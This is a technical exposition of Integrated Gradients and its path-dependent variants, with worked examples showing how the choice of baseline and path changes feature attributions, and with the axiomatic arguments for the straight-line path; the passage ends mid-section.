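# Adversarial and conservative variants of Integrated Gradients: how worst-case path choices change the explanation

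## What is Integrated Gradients, and what does it mean to search for its path?

Integrated Gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. Given an input, such as a photograph that a network has labelled "reflex camera", it assigns each feature (here, each pixel) a number called an attribution, which is the feature's share of the network's score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes it as still the most widely used method of its family.

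Integrated Gradients compares the input with a reference input, the baseline, and adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. The user has to choose both the baseline and the path, and for images these are usually an all-black picture and a straight line. In later methods, an optimisation procedure selects one or both, and it is often a procedure that security researchers first built to attack networks. A related question is how much credit a feature keeps under the choice least favourable to it. "Adversarial" and "conservative" are loose labels for this group of methods, and neither refers to one standard algorithm.

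### What a gradient measures, and when it is zero

Let $f$ be the network's score for one class and $x_i$ the value of feature $i$. The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the score changes as feature $i$ changes and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, and a single backward pass through the network computes it. In a linear model, the derivative is the feature's coefficient, so coefficient times value is a sensible measure of what the feature contributed. A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so the gradient at the input describes the score's behaviour only near that input.

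*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example of a tiny network in which this goes wrong. The network has two inputs, and its output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. This flattening is called saturation. When both inputs equal 1, both partial derivatives are zero. Setting either input alone to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other input keeps it at 1. Yet setting both to 0 would reduce the output to 0, so together the inputs account for all of it.

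Large networks saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, from black to their normal intensity and recorded an image classifier's score for its top class. The score flattened for every photograph, and for most of them it did so when the pixels had only a fifth of their final brightness. The network's final squashing function did not cause this, because the raw scores before it flattened as well.

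Their photograph of a reflex camera illustrates the consequence. The network scored the label at 0.9938, and most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction did not need the pixels there, despite their large gradients.

### The formula, and a small example

Integrated Gradients collects gradients on the way to the input, where the score is still moving. With $x'$ for the baseline and $x$ for the input, the attribution of feature $i$ is

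$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line between them. If the baseline is black, these points are dimmed copies of the photograph. The integral is the average of the partial derivative over the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. On the two-input network above, with a baseline of (0, 0), each partial derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. Each input therefore gets ½, whereas the plain gradient gave it 0.

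A second function, also small enough to check by hand, brings out what saturation hides:

$$f(a,b) = 2a + b + 4ab, \qquad \text{baseline } (0,0), \qquad \text{input } (1,1).$$

The output is 0 at the baseline and 7 at the input. The partial derivatives are $2 + 4b$ for $a$ and $1 + 4a$ for $b$. On the straight line both features equal $\alpha$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \int_0^1 (2 + 4\alpha)\,d\alpha = 4, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_b = \int_0^1 (1 + 4\alpha)\,d\alpha = 3 .$$

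Feature $a$ gets the 2 from its own term plus half of the 4 from the product term, and $b$ gets the 1 from its own term plus the other half. The product term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. The mixed partial derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial a\,\partial b$ measures this interaction and equals 4 everywhere for this function. The gradient at the input is (6, 5). If its components were used as attributions, they would add up to 11, well above the function's output.

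The attributions 4 and 3 add up to 7, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Integrated Gradients always has this property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The proof starts with the chain rule, by which the output's rate of change along the line is a sum of terms, one for each feature. Integrating each term from baseline to input gives that feature's attribution, and integrating the whole sum gives the total change in output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The attributions therefore add up to the total change. When the baseline's score is near zero, as a black image's usually is, they add up to roughly the input's score.

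Nothing in the proof needs the line to be straight. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any smooth path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. A path method credits feature $i$ with

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha ,$$

and the straight line gives back Integrated Gradients. Completeness holds for every such path. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, carry this further: their path runs through probability distributions over inputs instead of through single inputs, and the attributions still add up, this time to the change in the model's average output.

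Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is split among the features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that completeness gives a single equation with one unknown per feature, so infinitely many sets of attributions satisfy it. With two features, only the difference between their attributions remains free. In the example, completeness requires the sum of 7, but the difference of 1 results from choosing the straight line. A path on which one feature reached its final value before the other would split the interaction differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a set of axioms, including equal credit for features that play symmetrical roles.

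The formula comes from the economics of cost sharing, where Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed it in a 1974 book. There, $f$ is the cost of a project as a function of how much each participant demands, and the problem is how much to charge each participant. If $a$ and $b$ are two departments' demands on a shared service, the total cost is 7, and the Aumann-Shapley rule charges the departments 4 and 3. The 2017 paper acknowledges this origin, and Sarpong and Commey write out the Aumann-Shapley charge for a differentiable cost function to show that it is the same integral.

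### The sum that software computes

For a deep network the integral has no convenient closed form, so software approximates it with a sum. It averages the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line and multiplies by the distance each feature travels. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, although they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the difference in output, so if they do not, $m$ is too small. In the example, 20 steps give 4.1 and 3.1, which overshoot the total by about 3 per cent, and 300 steps give 4.007 and 3.007. A single step gives (6, 5), the same as the plain gradient. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) use 200 steps from a black image for every path method they compare in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*,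 and describe this as standard practice.

The straight line may be a poor place to collect gradients, because much of it runs through saturated regions, where the class score barely changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, followed the score along the line for 2,500 ImageNet images and three networks. On average, the score had completed 90 per cent of its rise by $\alpha$ = 0.28, 0.38 and 0.49 in the three networks. The rest of the line accounts for only a tenth of the change in score, yet the attribution vector from that stretch was 1.7 to 2.5 times as large overall as the one from the stretch where the score was rising. This is possible because positive and negative attributions cancel when summed, but both still appear in the picture a user sees, where those from the plateau show up as noise.

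Murphy and Shrestha found a different weakness using functions of two features. They placed a bump in the function's output and moved it around a circle, always far from the point whose attribution they were measuring. The attribution changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point. An attribution can therefore depend on how the model behaves at inputs that have little to do with the one being explained, because the line passes through them. Both findings are reasons to look for a better path. They also suggest that someone who wanted a particular explanation might be able to search for a path that produces it.

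### What an optimiser can choose

Many of the search methods come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, by optimisation, so that the model changes its prediction. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the term to Szegedy and colleagues and notes that a human still recognises the original class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call the change "intentionally worst-case". They take the gradient of the network's training loss with respect to the input, keep only the sign of each entry, and shift each pixel by the same tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign. A shift about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed a classifier's label for a photograph.

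Such small shifts work because their effects add up across many features. In a linear model with $n$ features whose weights have average size $w$, the shifts change the output by $\varepsilon w n$, which grows with $n" even though no single feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a related result for convolutional networks with random weights, under some conditions on their shape. With high probability, a single gradient step reaches an adversarial example, typically at a distance of order $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ from an input $x$ with $d$ features. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. If trained networks behave similarly, a short walk along the gradient leads from an ordinary input to a point where the model gives another answer. Integrated Gradients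 can use that point as its baseline and the walk as its path.

A path-based explanation can involve optimisation in four places: the baseline, the path, the input, and the summary of many results. Papers do not always distinguish between them, although a search in each place answers a different question.

Searching over baselines changes what is being explained. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that an explicit baseline makes clear which question is being asked. For a weather model, the baseline could be a climatological mean for the day, a reference forecast or another run of the same ensemble, and each choice corresponds to a different question. In the running example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) cuts the total attribution from 7 to 5 and gives all 5 to $b$, because $a$ no longer changes between the baseline and the input. Boundary-based Integrated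 Gradients, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues review, uses an adversarial baseline, which is the closest adversarial example to the explained input. The 2017 paper had warned against such baselines because artefacts of their construction can appear in the attributions.

If the baseline and the input are fixed, changing the path between them moves credit from one feature to another without changing the total. Guided Integrated Gradients builds its path step by step, using the model being explained. Each step moves only the features with the smallest partial derivatives, for instance the lowest tenth, to their final values. A path chosen by optimisation in this way is a searched path. Some methods search for an endpoint as well as a path. Adversarial Gradient Integration descends from the input until it reaches an adversarial example and integrates along the descent, and *IG2* (2024)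 also builds both its baseline and its path from gradients. When the map from such a method differs from the standard one, the new endpoint and the new path may both be responsible.

An attribution attack keeps the explanation method fixed and searches for a small change to the input that alters the attributions but not the prediction. Myana and colleagues start from the problem that changes too small to see can completely alter an image's attribution map. A user can learn from a successful attack how far to trust a map when the input is slightly noisy or comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, but not what another path would have given for the original input.

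Finally, a search can be used to summarise many attributions. Several methods already average multiple attributions per feature. Expected Gradients averages over baselines drawn from a distribution, and Stick-breaking Path Integration, which *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes among other path methods, averages over random paths. An average can hide a wide spread. The attribution range shows this spread as the interval between the lowest and highest attributions a feature gets over a stated set of paths or baselines, and an optimiser searches for the two ends. A conservative attribution is the credit the feature keeps under every path or baseline in the set, so a pixel whose attribution ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 would keep 0.1.

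"Conservative" here means cautious, but the same literature also uses the word in its unrelated vector calculus sense, which causes confusion. In vector calculus, a vector field is conservative if its integral between two points does not depend on the path. The gradient of $f$ is such a field, so the attributions add up to the same total on every path with the same endpoints. Wang and colleagues note that some authors also use "conservative" as a name for completeness. Both of these uses concern the total, while the cautious sense concerns a single feature's share, which depends on the path wherever the feature interacts with others.

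## How far can a different path move the credit?

For a model with two features, the answer is an area that one can draw on graph paper. Put the baseline at $(0,0)$ and the input at $(A,B)$, with $A$ and $B$ positive, and join them by a monotone path, on which $a$ and $b$ only ever increase. Let $a$ run along the horizontal axis and let $h(a)$ be the height of the path, that is, the value of $b$ when the first feature has reached $a$. The credit of $a$ is the integral of $\partial f/\partial a$ along the path. Where the path runs straight up, $a$ stands still and collects nothing, so

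$$\text{credit}_a=\int_0^A \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\big(a,h(a)\big)\,da .$$

The partial derivative at height $h(a)$ equals its value at height 0 plus whatever it gains on the way up, and the mixed partial derivative is the rate of that gain:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\big(a,h(a)\big)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}(a,0)+\int_0^{h(a)}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial b}(a,b)\,db .$$

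Now integrate over $a$. The first term becomes a difference of two outputs, and the second becomes an integral over the region under the path:

$$\text{credit}_a=f(A,0)-f(0,0)+\iint_{\text{under the path}}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial b}\,db\,da .$$

The difference $f(A,0)-f(0,0)$ is the effect of moving $a$ while $b$ stays at its baseline, and it is the same for every path. The double integral is the part of the interaction that goes to $a$. By the same argument with the features swapped, $b$ gets the effect of moving $b$ alone plus the integral over the region above the path. The two regions together fill the rectangle between baseline and input, so lowering the path transfers part of the interaction from $a$ to $b$.

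Sun and Sundararajan first compared two paths by the region between them in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011), six years before the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients. They used Stokes' theorem, which turns an integral around a closed curve into an integral over the region inside it. If two paths meet only at their ends, the credits they give to a feature differ by the integral of the mixed partial derivative over the region between them. The speed of travel along a path doesn't affect the credit, which depends only on the points the path visits and their order.

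### A reversed ranking and a changed sign

In the running example, $f(a,b)=2a+b+4ab$ with input $(1,1)$, the mixed partial derivative is 4 everywhere, so the double integral is 4 times an area. If $s$ is the area under the path, $a$ gets $2+4s$ and $b$ gets $5-4s$.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Area under the path | Credit of $a$ | Credit of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ first, then $b$ | 0 | 2 | 5 |
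| the curve $b=a^2$ | 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| straight line | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| $b$ first, then $a$ | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The straight line ranks $a$ above $b$, but moving $a$ first ranks $b$ far above $a$. The credits are equal when the area is 3/8, so a path with a modest dip below the straight line can reverse the order. One such path is the curve $b=a^2$, which passes through $b=0.25$ when $a=0.5$. All four rows explain the same model output against the same baseline. Sarpong and Commey do not consider such a disagreement to be necessarily an error.

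The sign of an attribution can change as well. Take

$$f(a,b)=a+b-3ab,$$

again from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Either feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but the two together lower it to $-1$. The mixed partial derivative is $-3$, so $a$ gets $1-3s$. If $a$ moves first it gets 1 and $b$ gets $-2$; if $b$ moves first the numbers trade places. Each feature therefore ranges from $-2$ to 1, and the straight line gives both of them $-0.5$. On the curve $b=a^2$ the credit of $a$ is exactly 0. A heat map that paints positive attributions red and negative ones blue could show $a$ in either colour or leave it blank, depending on a choice that the person reading the map usually never sees.

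### Models for which the path makes no difference

The area formula also shows when the choice of path is harmless: if the mixed partial derivative is zero throughout the rectangle, the double integral vanishes for every path. The general theorem covers any number of features. For a model with continuous second derivatives on a box of inputs, all attributions are independent of the path, for every pair of endpoints, exactly when all the mixed partial derivatives vanish. That happens exactly when the model is a sum of one-feature functions,

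$$f(x)=c+\sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

and feature $i$ then gets $f_i(x_i)-f_i(x'_i)$ on every path.

If $f$ is a sum of functions of single features, the credits do not depend on the path, because $\partial f/\partial x_i$ depends on $x_i$ alone. Conversely, if the mixed partial derivative for features $i$ and $j$ is nonzero at some point, then by continuity it keeps its sign on a small rectangle around that point. Two paths can coincide everywhere except at this rectangle, where one goes along the bottom and up the right side and the other goes up the left side and along the top. The credits of $i$ then differ by the integral of the mixed partial derivative over the rectangle, which is nonzero. If the rectangle lies in the box spanned by the baseline and the input, both paths can be monotone. Allowing only monotone paths therefore does not remove the dependence on the path, although it does make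 interactions outside that box irrelevant.

Sun and Sundararajan proved that, on a sum of one-feature functions, every complete attribution method gives the same attributions, whether or not it uses a path, provided that it adds up over sums of models and gives no credit to features the model ignores. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, applied Stokes' theorem to models with up to three features and found that the path doesn't affect the credit when the mixed partial derivatives are zero. They also observed that, if the only interactions are products of two features, a change of path shifts the credit in proportion to the area it sweeps out.

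The full equivalence, in both directions and for any number of features, is Theorem 7.7 of Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*. Cheng's subject is why a recommender or search system places one item above another, so the path runs from the features of one item to those of the other. For two paths $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ with the same ends, and any surface $\Sigma$ that they bound, the credits of feature $i$ differ by

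$$\text{credit}_i(\gamma_1)-\text{credit}_i(\gamma_0)=\sum_{j\neq i}\int_\Sigma \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_i}\,dx_j\wedge dx_i .$$

The symbol $dx_j\wedge dx_i$ stands for the signed area of the surface's projection onto the plane of features $j$ and $i$, where the sign depends on which way the surface faces. Each feature that interacts with $i$ adds its own term, so a feature that interacts with no others has a fixed credit, even if the others interact among themselves. For example, if we added a third feature to the running example through a separate term $5c$, $c$ would get a credit of 5 at the input $(1,1,1)$ on every path, while the split of the product term between $a$ and $b$ would still depend on the path. Nonlinearity alone doesn't make the credit depend on the path. The function $a^3+e^b$ is nonlinear, but every path splits its change between $a$ and $b$ in the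 same way.

Many networks do not meet the requirement of continuous second derivatives. A common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so a network made of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Inside each piece the mixed partial derivatives are zero, so software that computes them will return zero at almost every point. The attributions still depend on the path because the inputs interact at the boundaries between pieces, where the gradient jumps.

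The saturating network of Shrikumar and colleagues outputs $a+b$ up to a limit of 1. On a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $a$ receives credit equal to its increase until the path meets the line $a+b=1$, and none after that. Its credit is therefore its value at the crossing, which is 1 if $a$ moves first, 0 if it moves last, and ½ on the straight path. A test for path dependence has to measure how the gradient changes over a distance, because the second derivative at a point misses the gradient's jump at $a+b=1$.

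Ward and colleagues measured how much the path can matter in a trained model, using a toy problem designed to bring out the difference. They drew 600 points from two elongated clusters centred on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so that the two features were strongly correlated, and trained an ensemble of decision trees to separate two classes. They then used two methods to explain the scores of 20 points along the line through the clusters, with the 600 points as baselines. One method followed straight lines, using an extension of Integrated Gradients that handles the jumps in a tree's output. The other averaged the credit from the two paths that change one feature at a time.

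At first, the straight-line path and the average over the one-at-a-time paths both gave the two features nearly equal credit. Ward and colleagues then spread extra training points evenly over the surrounding region and retrained the model. With 100 extra points, the average over the one-at-a-time paths gave the first feature more than twice as much credit as the second for some of the explained points. With 200, the ratio reached 6. The straight-line attributions changed much less.

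The difference arises because a one-at-a-time path goes through a corner of the rectangle, where one feature has its final value and the other still has its baseline value. When the features are correlated, such combinations are rare in the data, and the model's output there depends on a handful of training points. The area formula weights those corners no less than the middle of the rectangle, so a wide attribution range can come from the model's behaviour at inputs that rarely occur. Ward and colleagues do not call either method better in general, but recommend the straight line when there is no reason to prefer another path, because it usually stays closer to the data.

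### Paths that go round in circles

All the ranges so far assume monotone paths. Without that restriction a search for the worst path never ends, because there is no worst path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give an example with $f(a,b)=ab$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Before setting off along the straight line, their path goes clockwise around the unit square $n$ times. On each circuit it climbs the left side, where $a=0$ and the change in $b$ has no effect on the output. It then crosses the top, where $b=1$ and $a$ earns 1. Coming down the right side costs $b$ a credit of 1, and the return along the bottom changes nothing. After $n$ circuits and the straight line, the attributions are

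$$(0.5+n,\;0.5-n).$$

The attributions add up to 1 for every $n$, so a completeness check does not detect the shift in credit. Anticlockwise circuits shift credit in the opposite direction. In the running example, each clockwise circuit moves 4 from $b$ to $a$, so 250 of them change the attributions from $(4,3)$ to $(1004,-997)$.

Averaging over paths does not necessarily give a definite credit. Lundstrom and colleagues construct an average in which each path makes twice as many circuits as the one before, in the opposite direction, and has half the weight. The doubling and halving cancel, so the paths alternately add and subtract one unit of credit, and the average does not converge.

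Even a single detour can produce an odd explanation. With the same function and baseline, let the input be $(1,0)$, so that $b$ and the output are both 0 at both ends. A path that raises $b$ to 1, then moves $a$ to 1, then lowers $b$ back to 0 gives the attributions $(1,-1)$. The second feature gets negative credit only because the path changed it, since its value is the same in the baseline and the input. On a monotone path, such a feature never moves, so its credit is zero.

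Monotone paths prevent both problems, because such a path stays inside the box between baseline and input and passes through each feature's values only once. The credit of feature $i$ then satisfies

$$|\text{credit}_i|\le |x_i-x'_i|\cdot \max\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where the maximum is over the box. Every attribution range over monotone paths is therefore finite, as long as the gradient is. In the running example, $\partial f/\partial a=2+4b$ lies between 2 and 6 on the unit square. Since $a$ travels a distance of 1, its credit must lie between 2 and 6 too, and the two one-at-a-time paths reach those limits. A cap on the length of the path would also keep the range finite, but it would leave the range dependent on an arbitrary number, and it would still allow short detours like the one that debited an unchanged feature.

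The restriction to monotone paths needs stating because definitions of path methods do not always include it. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients shows only monotone paths and mentions monotonicity in the text, but omits it from the formal definition. They also see some use for non-monotone paths. When an input brightens along a straight line, the activation of a unit inside the network can rise and then fall, so an attribution to such units may follow a path that is not monotone in them. The user moves input features directly, so attributions to those features give no comparable reason to let a feature reverse direction.

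### Moving a feature first or last

Finding the ends of a finite range generally requires a search over paths, but in one important case each end is a difference between two outputs. If no feature decreases between the baseline and the input, and every mixed partial derivative is zero or positive throughout the box, then raising one feature never weakens the effect of raising another. A feature's smallest credit over all monotone paths is then its effect when it moves first, and its largest is its effect when it moves last.

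To prove this, write $x_{-i}$ for the input values of all features except $i$, and $x'_{-i}$ for their baseline values. At any moment on a monotone path $\gamma$, the other features lie somewhere between these two. Because the mixed partial derivatives are not negative, $\partial f/\partial x_i$ can only rise, or stay the same, as the other features increase. Hence

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma_i,x'_{-i})\;\le\;\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma)\;\le\;\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma_i,x_{-i}).$$

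Multiply all three by the speed of feature $i$, which is never negative, and integrate along the path. The middle becomes the credit of $i$. On the left and right only feature $i$ varies, so each integral is a difference of two outputs:

$$f(x_i,x'_{-i})-f(x')\;\le\;\text{credit}_i\;\le\;f(x)-f(x'_i,x_{-i}).$$

The lower bound is the credit of $i$ on any one-at-a-time path that moves $i$ first, and the upper bound is its credit on any such path that moves $i$ last. These paths are monotone, so the bounds are the minimum and maximum credit $i$ can get on a monotone path.

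This applies to a business example from Sun and Sundararajan, in which a firm's spending on a foreign part is the product of the amount it buys, the price in foreign currency and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. The manufacturing department controls the amount and the procurement department negotiates the price, so the firm could use the attributions to apportion blame for the extra 86. There are six paths that change the three features one at a time.

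| Order of change | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| amount, price, rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| amount, rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 |
| price, amount, rate | 12 | 44 | 30 |
| price, rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 |
| rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 |
| rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 |
| straight line | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 |

All three quantities are positive and rise, so the bounds hold. The amount's credit ranges from 1 to 18, the price's from 44 to 82.5, and the exchange rate's from 2 to 30. The price gets the most credit whatever the path, because its minimum of 44 is higher than the maximum for either of the others. The order of the other two depends on the path. In the first row, the exchange rate gets 30 and the amount gets 1, but in the sixth, the amount gets 18 and the exchange rate gets 2.

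The minima add up to 47 and the maxima to 130.5, while the true total is 86, so reporting the minima as the explanation leaves part of the change unassigned. Sun and Sundararajan also get 130.5 when they multiply each feature's change by the partial derivative at the final values, and they present this as a failure of completeness. For a product like this one, that method credits every feature as if it had moved last, though only one feature can.

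Economists call a cost function supermodular when its mixed partial derivatives are positive. *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Purchasing a Shareable Resource* (2014) cites a result for games in which participants choose their own demands and a path determines their charges. If the cost function is supermodular, each participant's marginal cost also rises with its own demand, and preferences meet some conditions, the game has a single equilibrium that no group can improve on by changing its demands together. The sign of the mixed partial derivatives therefore affects both the charges and how people respond to them.

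If all the mixed partial derivatives are negative or zero, the inequalities reverse, and a feature gets its maximum credit by moving first. The function $a+b-3ab$ and the saturating network both behave this way. When one feature of a pair rises and the other falls on the way to the input, a positive mixed partial derivative acts like a negative one. This doesn't happen with a black baseline, because pixels can only brighten, but with a grey image or another photograph as the baseline, some pixels brighten and others darken.

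### When the extreme path is a curve

A trained network rarely has interactions of only one sign. In a region where two pixels together form an edge they may reinforce each other, and elsewhere one may make the other redundant. Once the mixed partial derivative changes sign inside the box, the one-at-a-time paths can miss the extremes altogether. Consider

$$f(a,b)=3a^2b-3ab^2,$$

from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The output is 0 at all four corners of the square, so moving $a$ first gives $(0,0)$ and moving $b$ first also gives $(0,0)$. Someone who checked only these two paths would conclude that neither feature ever gets any credit. On the straight line, however, $\partial f/\partial a=3\alpha^2$ and $\partial f/\partial b=-3\alpha^2$, so the attributions are $(1,-1)$.

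This result follows from the area formula. The mixed partial derivative is $6(a-b)$, which is positive below the diagonal and negative above it. The credit to $a$ is largest when the region under the path contains all of the positive part and none of the negative part, which is exactly the region under the straight line. One of the one-at-a-time paths has no region beneath it, and the other has the whole square, where the positive and negative parts cancel.

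An MIT OpenCourseWare recitation solves a closely related problem, finding the closed curve that minimizes a given line integral. Green's theorem, the two-dimensional case of Stokes' theorem, converts the line integral into an integral over the enclosed region. The best curve therefore encloses the region where the new integrand is negative, and in the recitation the boundary of that region is an ellipse.

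A monotone path has less freedom than a closed curve because it can follow such a boundary only where the boundary does not fall from left to right. This is why the range of $a$ in the example, 0 to 1, does not extend below 0. To make the credit negative, a path would have to rise early to take in the negative part in the upper left of the square. But it could not come down again, so further to the right it would take in at least as much of the positive part.

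With three or more features, the one-at-a-time paths that give a feature its highest and lowest credit can be ones where it moves neither first nor last. An example is the function $f(a,b,c)=a(b-c)$ on paths from all zeros to all ones. The credit of $a$ is 0 if it moves first, because $b$ and $c$ are then both 0, and 0 if it moves last, because they are then both 1. Its credit is 1 if $b$ moves before it and $c$ after, and $-1$ if $c$ moves before it and $b$ after.

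Sun and Sundararajan proved that for multilinear functions, no monotone path can move a feature's credit outside the range given by the one-at-a-time paths. Multilinear functions are sums of products in which no feature appears more than once in a product. For these functions, the credits on any monotone path are a weighted average of the credits on the one-at-a-time paths, with the same weights for every feature, so they cannot be more extreme. In the running example, a path with area $s$ beneath it gives weight $s$ to moving $b$ first and $1-s$ to moving $a$ first. The theorem does not apply to $3a^2b-3ab^2$ because it contains squared terms.

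Finding the best order takes a lot of computation, even for a multilinear function. A feature's credit on a one-at-a-time path depends only on which features moved before it, and with $n$ features there are $2^{n-1}$ possible sets of predecessors. That is 524,288 sets for a table with 20 columns. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 features if each pixel is one feature, and no computer could try all the sets. A neural network is generally not multilinear, so its extreme path may be a curve through the interior of the box. Algorithms that choose a path by following the model's gradients avoid the enumeration, but they are not guaranteed in general to reach either end of the range.

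## Is there one right path?

A wide attribution range would matter little if one path were correct and the others were mistakes. Sundararajan and colleagues argue in two steps that the straight line is the natural choice. First, some basic axioms exclude everything except path methods. Then a symmetry requirement excludes every path except the straight one. Later papers closed gaps in both steps by adding axioms, so the strength of the argument now depends on how reasonable those axioms are.

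### The basic axioms and averages of paths

The basic axioms include completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two models, its attributions be the same weighted sum of theirs. The dummy axiom gives zero credit to any feature the model ignores. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal structure differs.

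The first step relies on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. It applies to costs that start at zero and never fall when a participant demands more, and to rules that never charge anyone a negative amount. Such a rule satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The average can put all its weight on one path or spread it over many. The weights may depend on the baseline and the input, but must be the same for every cost function.

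In the running example, $f=2a+b+4ab$ on the unit square, any such rule assigns $a$ a credit between 2 and 6, and for every value in between, some such rule assigns it. The basic axioms therefore do not narrow the attribution range.

A network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions can be negative, and Friedman's assumptions do not carry over. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the 2017 claim is false without those assumptions. For $f=ab$, the earlier path that circles the unit square clockwise once and then follows the diagonal gives the attributions $(1.5,-0.5)$. This path method satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths could produce the negative attribution, because both features only increase along a monotone path and neither partial derivative of $f$ is negative on the square.

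Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get negative credit if no move from the baseline towards the input can lower the output. For models with continuous derivatives, only averages of monotone path methods satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom.

The proof turns the model into a cost function by adding a steep linear term. For example, the function $a+b-3ab$ has partial derivatives as low as $-2$ on the unit square. Adding $2a+2b$ gives $3a+3b-3ab$, which never falls as $a$ or $b$ rises, so Friedman's theorem applies to it. The dummy axiom and completeness fix the credit for the added terms at 2 for each feature, and linearity lets us subtract that credit, leaving an average over monotone paths for the original function. Without the new axiom, it is still unknown whether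 every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average over paths of some kind.

The repaired theorem extends to networks with ReLUs, provided that the paths do not run along the kinks where the gradient jumps. The straight line sometimes does. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the function $\max(a,b)$ has no partial derivatives where $a=b$. Every point on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ satisfies $a=b$, so Integrated Gradients is undefined there. A path just above the line gives all the credit to $b$, and a path just below it gives all the credit to $a$.

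### Interchangeable features

Two features are symmetric for a model if swapping their values never changes the output, as with $a$ and $b$ in the product $ab$. The symmetry axiom requires that two such features get equal credit when their baseline values are equal and their input values are equal. The curve $b=a^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ violates the axiom, because it splits the product's output of 1 into ⅓ for $a$ and ⅔ for $b$.

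A path might also dip below the diagonal and later rise above it, so that the two areas cancel and $ab$ gets an even split. The proof therefore uses a function that behaves like $ab$ only while the path is on one side of the diagonal and is constant before and after. There, the feature that lags behind gets more credit, because the other is already larger when the lagging one moves. So any monotone path that leaves the diagonal gives the two features unequal credit for some symmetric function.

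This argument covers only features whose values agree at both ends of the path. Lerma and Lucas noticed that a method can use the straight line in those cases and bend the path in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a compact example for inputs between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_i(t)=x'_i+(x_i-x'_i)\,t^{\,(x_i-x'_i)^2}.$$

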